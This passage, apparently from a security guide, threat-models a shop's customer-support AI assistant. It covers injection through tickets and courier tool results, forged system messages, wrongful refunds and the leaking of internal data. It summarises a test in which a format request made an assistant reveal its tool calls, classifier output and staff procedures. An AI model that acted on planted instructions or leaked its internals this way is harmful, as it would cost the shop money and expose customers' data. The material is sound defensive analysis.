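| Role labels and earlier turns: customers | Which text the filter skips, and how much weight the model gives it | The server assigns roles and uses its own stored conversation | Send a forged system message and a forged approval | Application developers | Unmeasured: correctly labelled text can still imitate another role |
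| Claims about an order or an approval: customers | Whether the shop owes a refund | Order record, login token, and approval tied to one refund | Reuse an old approval | Payments manager | Accepted: a false claim of damage can win up to £30 |
| Old tickets, with subject lines and file names: anyone who submits the form | What the assistant tells customers | Injection detector; tickets cannot decide a refund | Plant a harmless test instruction in a copy of the archive | Support manager | Unmeasured: how many targeted injections the detector misses |
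| Courier's tool description and results: the courier company | How the model uses the tool, and what it says about a parcel | The shop writes the description and keeps only the status and date from each result | Change both on a test server and inspect the prompt | Integration developer | Accepted: the courier can report a false status |
| Refund call: the model, influenced by any text in its prompt | Whether money leaves the shop | The tool accepts only an order number; the payment system enforces the limits | Try another customer's order, then a 21st refund in one day | Payments manager | Accepted: up to £600 a day in wrongful automatic refunds |
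| Explanation of a large refund: the model | Whether staff approve it | The server builds the approval page from the order record | Give the model a false reason and check that the page omits it | Support manager | Unmeasured: how often busy staff approve without reading |
| Saved notes: the model, influenced by tickets | How the assistant behaves in later sessions | Fixed fields only, such as preferred language | Try to save a sentence | Application developers | Accepted: a customer may get a reply in the wrong language |
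| Reply to the customer: the model | What the customer learns, and what the browser loads | The server sends only the answer, filters out internal data and blocks linked pictures | Put marker words in the prompt and tool results, then search replies in several formats | Application developers | Unmeasured: internal information reworded as ordinary prose |
| Guardrail service and gateway: administrators, and anyone who gains their access | Whether any check runs | Prompt upgrades; refunds fail closed; the refund limits are elsewhere | Stop the guardrail and request a refund | Gateway administrator | Accepted: refunds wait during an outage |

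Several rows lead to the refund call, so its limits cap the money an attacker can get through any of them. The losses in the table therefore shouldn't be added up. The limits don't protect the personal data in the tickets, which could leak through the reply.

The row for replies reflects a test by the security company Quarkslab. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a real customer-support assistant that refused every direct question about itself and never revealed its system prompt. When the testers asked for answers in a different format, it disclosed its tool calls and their arguments, retrieved documents, the output of its safety classifier, and internal procedures for support staff. El Yadini then built a simplified copy in which the server passes the model's output to the browser unchanged. The copy shows how the leak works but not how often the attack would succeed.

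El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. This makes sense for data with a recognisable form, such as a tool call. A filter could still miss an internal procedure that the model has paraphrased, so the shop should also leave out of the prompt anything that customers mustn't learn.

### Two published guardrail threat models

Some guardrail developers publish threat models of their own software. llmshieldr's *Threat Model* covers an R package, and LlmGuard's covers an Elixir library.

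| | llmshieldr | LlmGuard |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Prompts, retrieved text, tool arguments and results, streamed output, and token budgets | Injection, jailbreaks, data leaks, harmful content, and excessive use |
| Relies on | An application that authorises tool calls and isolates tools | Attacks that resemble known patterns, and frequent updates to those patterns |
| Leaves out | Sandboxing, tool authorisation, full coverage of other languages, and compromised suppliers | Tool calls and tool descriptions, which are missing from its lists of attack surfaces |
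| What remains | A list of partly covered areas, most with the missing evidence or control | Four known limitations, and criteria for accepting some risks |

The most useful part of llmshieldr's document is the list of partly covered areas. The package has several checks for disguised injections but still needs a larger set of adversarial tests. For poisoned documents, it can restrict sources and flag anomalies, but it doesn't score where a text came from. A developer at the shop could copy these entries almost directly into the "unmeasured" gaps. The document also includes a warning against describing the package as a guarantee of safety or of complete coverage of OWASP's list.

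LlmGuard's document covers more kinds of attack and explains each in more detail. It uses STRIDE, and classes prompt injection as tampering and jailbreaking as elevation of privilege. In one scenario, a hostile user asks a support chatbot for every customer record, and the software blocks the attack because the message contains a well-known phrase. The scenario doesn't show what would happen if the attacker chose different words, but the document lists new attack patterns and subtle manipulation as known limitations.

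Neither document covers who can change the metadata that tells a guardrail what to examine. LlmGuard lists "metadata" only as something that could leak in the output. llmshieldr lists its policy configuration as an asset but doesn't mark a trust boundary where someone could edit it. A shop that adopted either document unchanged would have no row in its threat model for a customer who switches off a check.

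### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

LlmGuard's document claims that input validation blocks 90% of attacks, pattern detection 95% and machine-learning classification 99%, and that output validation brings 99.9% "coverage". It gives no test results for these figures and doesn't specify whether each is for one layer alone or for all the layers so far. One attack in 20 million would get through all four layers if each figure is for one layer and the layers fail independently, but one in 1,000 would if the figures are running totals.

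Independence makes a large difference even with two layers. Suppose one detector misses 10% of attacks and another misses 20%. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first misses 100. If the detectors' misses are independent, the second misses 20% of those 100, so 20 attacks (2%) get past both. If the second misses every attack that the first missed, all 100 (10%) get through.

In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

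Multiplying the two overall miss rates is correct only when the last term equals the second detector's ordinary miss rate. Without information about how the misses overlap, the combined rate for this pair could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. It would be 0% only if the second detector caught everything the first missed.

Two detectors are likely to miss the same attacks when they have similar training data or look for the same signs. Suppose 10% of attacks read like ordinary staff notes and neither detector recognises them. These could be the only attacks the first detector misses, in which case adding the second would catch nothing more. Both detectors can also fail because of a mistake elsewhere, such as a label that wrongly exempts the ticket from both. An attacker who learns which wording gets through will keep using it, so the average miss rate will no longer describe the attacks the shop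 receives.

A second detector also adds false alarms. If the two detectors wrongly flag 1% and 2% of harmless texts, and either one can block, together they block between 2% and 3%. The shop can run both detectors on the same texts and count the attacks that both miss and the harmless texts that either one flags.

Adding a control that fails for a different reason is usually better. The refund limit doesn't depend on a ticket's wording, so an injection that gets past both detectors still can't raise the limit. The limit could still fail because of, say, a bug in the payment system, but a cleverly worded ticket is unlikely to cause such a failure.

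### Accepted, unmeasured and unknown gaps

Each accepted gap should have a limit, the name of the person who agreed to it, and an end date for the agreement. The payments manager can accept a possible loss of £600 a day because the payment system enforces that limit. Nobody can accept "some injections may get through" in the same way, because it doesn't specify a loss.

The two kinds are easy to mix up, as in LlmGuard's acceptance criteria, which allow a company to accept the risk of novel jailbreaks if fewer than 0.1% succeed. The company can't test jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, so this gap stays unmeasured whatever the criterion.

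An *unknown* gap is one that nobody has thought of, so it has no row. A long series of failed attacks can hide one. In Quarkslab's test, the first 129 attempts all failed. If these had been independent attempts at one kind of attack, they would have suggested a success rate below about 2.3%. The testers then tried a new kind of request, which produced a leak on the second attempt. The 129 failures were good evidence about direct questions but provided no evidence about the new method.

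The shop can prepare for unknown gaps with logs and with limits that apply whatever the route of attack. David C recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can give early warning. A customer who received 130 consecutive refusals would stand out in the logs only if somebody had set an alert for it. The logs would also contain customers' personal data, so they need their own row in the threat model.

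### When to review the table

Some changes should trigger a review of particular rows:

- a new tool, or a higher refund limit, because the same injection could then do more damage;
- a new group of people who can write to a store, such as commenters on the help pages;
- a new model, gateway version or guardrail configuration, which may change what a check examines;
- a change to an outside supplier's tool;
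- an attack, a near miss or an unexplained rise in alerts;
- the departure of a row's owner.

A less visible trigger is other systems starting to depend on the assistant. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives the example of an organisation that checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker who compromises one of its minor tools can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted agent. If the shop's accounting software began to act on the assistant's messages, the reply row would need new controls even though the assistant had not changed.

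The shop also needs to review its threat model regularly, since attack methods change even when its system doesn't. ATLAS now has monthly releases, according to Cunningham and Dotter. A small shop could check each release for techniques that match its tools, and repeat the tests in its table every three months.

### Can prompt injection be solved?

Security specialists disagree about how closely prompt injection resembles older attacks. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats it as a modern form of classical web injection, because in both cases a system treats data as instructions. NIST also compares the underlying flaw to the one behind SQL injection. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar cure exists. Current language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which guards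 against SQL injection.

These positions are closer than they sound. Two flaws can share a cause without sharing a remedy, so NIST and *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* can make the comparison without assuming a complete fix. David C says only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. That judgement is about how language models work now, and a future design with separate channels for data and instructions could change it.

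The research on defences so far supports David C.'s view. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that defences reduce the risk but provide no general solution, and that the problem lies in the architecture. Isolating untrusted text, for example, is effective but makes it harder for an agent to combine information from several sources. The studies also used different agents, attacks and definitions of success, so their figures are hard to compare.

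The strongest argument that the problem is solvable comes from designs such as CaMeL, which stop a planted ticket from adding a payment to the plan but not from distorting a summary. These designs solve one precisely defined part of the problem, and the rest still needs containment.

For David C, containment means treating injection as a permanent risk that no product can remove, and relying mainly on ordinary software rules to restrict what the system can do. David C also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. SQL injection caused about a decade of breaches and data leaks before safer defaults made it rare, and David C expects a similar wave of incidents if developers add language models to most applications without planning for injection.

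The six-agency guidance, which the National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote, is stricter and tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies also want people to keep approving high-impact actions. A £30 refund might count as low-risk, but the tickets contain personal data, so a strict reading would keep the assistant away from them. David C's test would allow the shop to use the assistant if the shop could tolerate the remaining risk.

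The shop can apply the same distinction to a supplier that claims to have solved prompt injection, by asking exactly what the product guarantees. If the guarantee is that text from a ticket can never choose the recipient of a payment, the shop can test it and enter it in the control column. A claim that the product "blocks 99% of attacks" is a measurement on somebody else's attacks, so the row for old tickets would still have an unmeasured gap.
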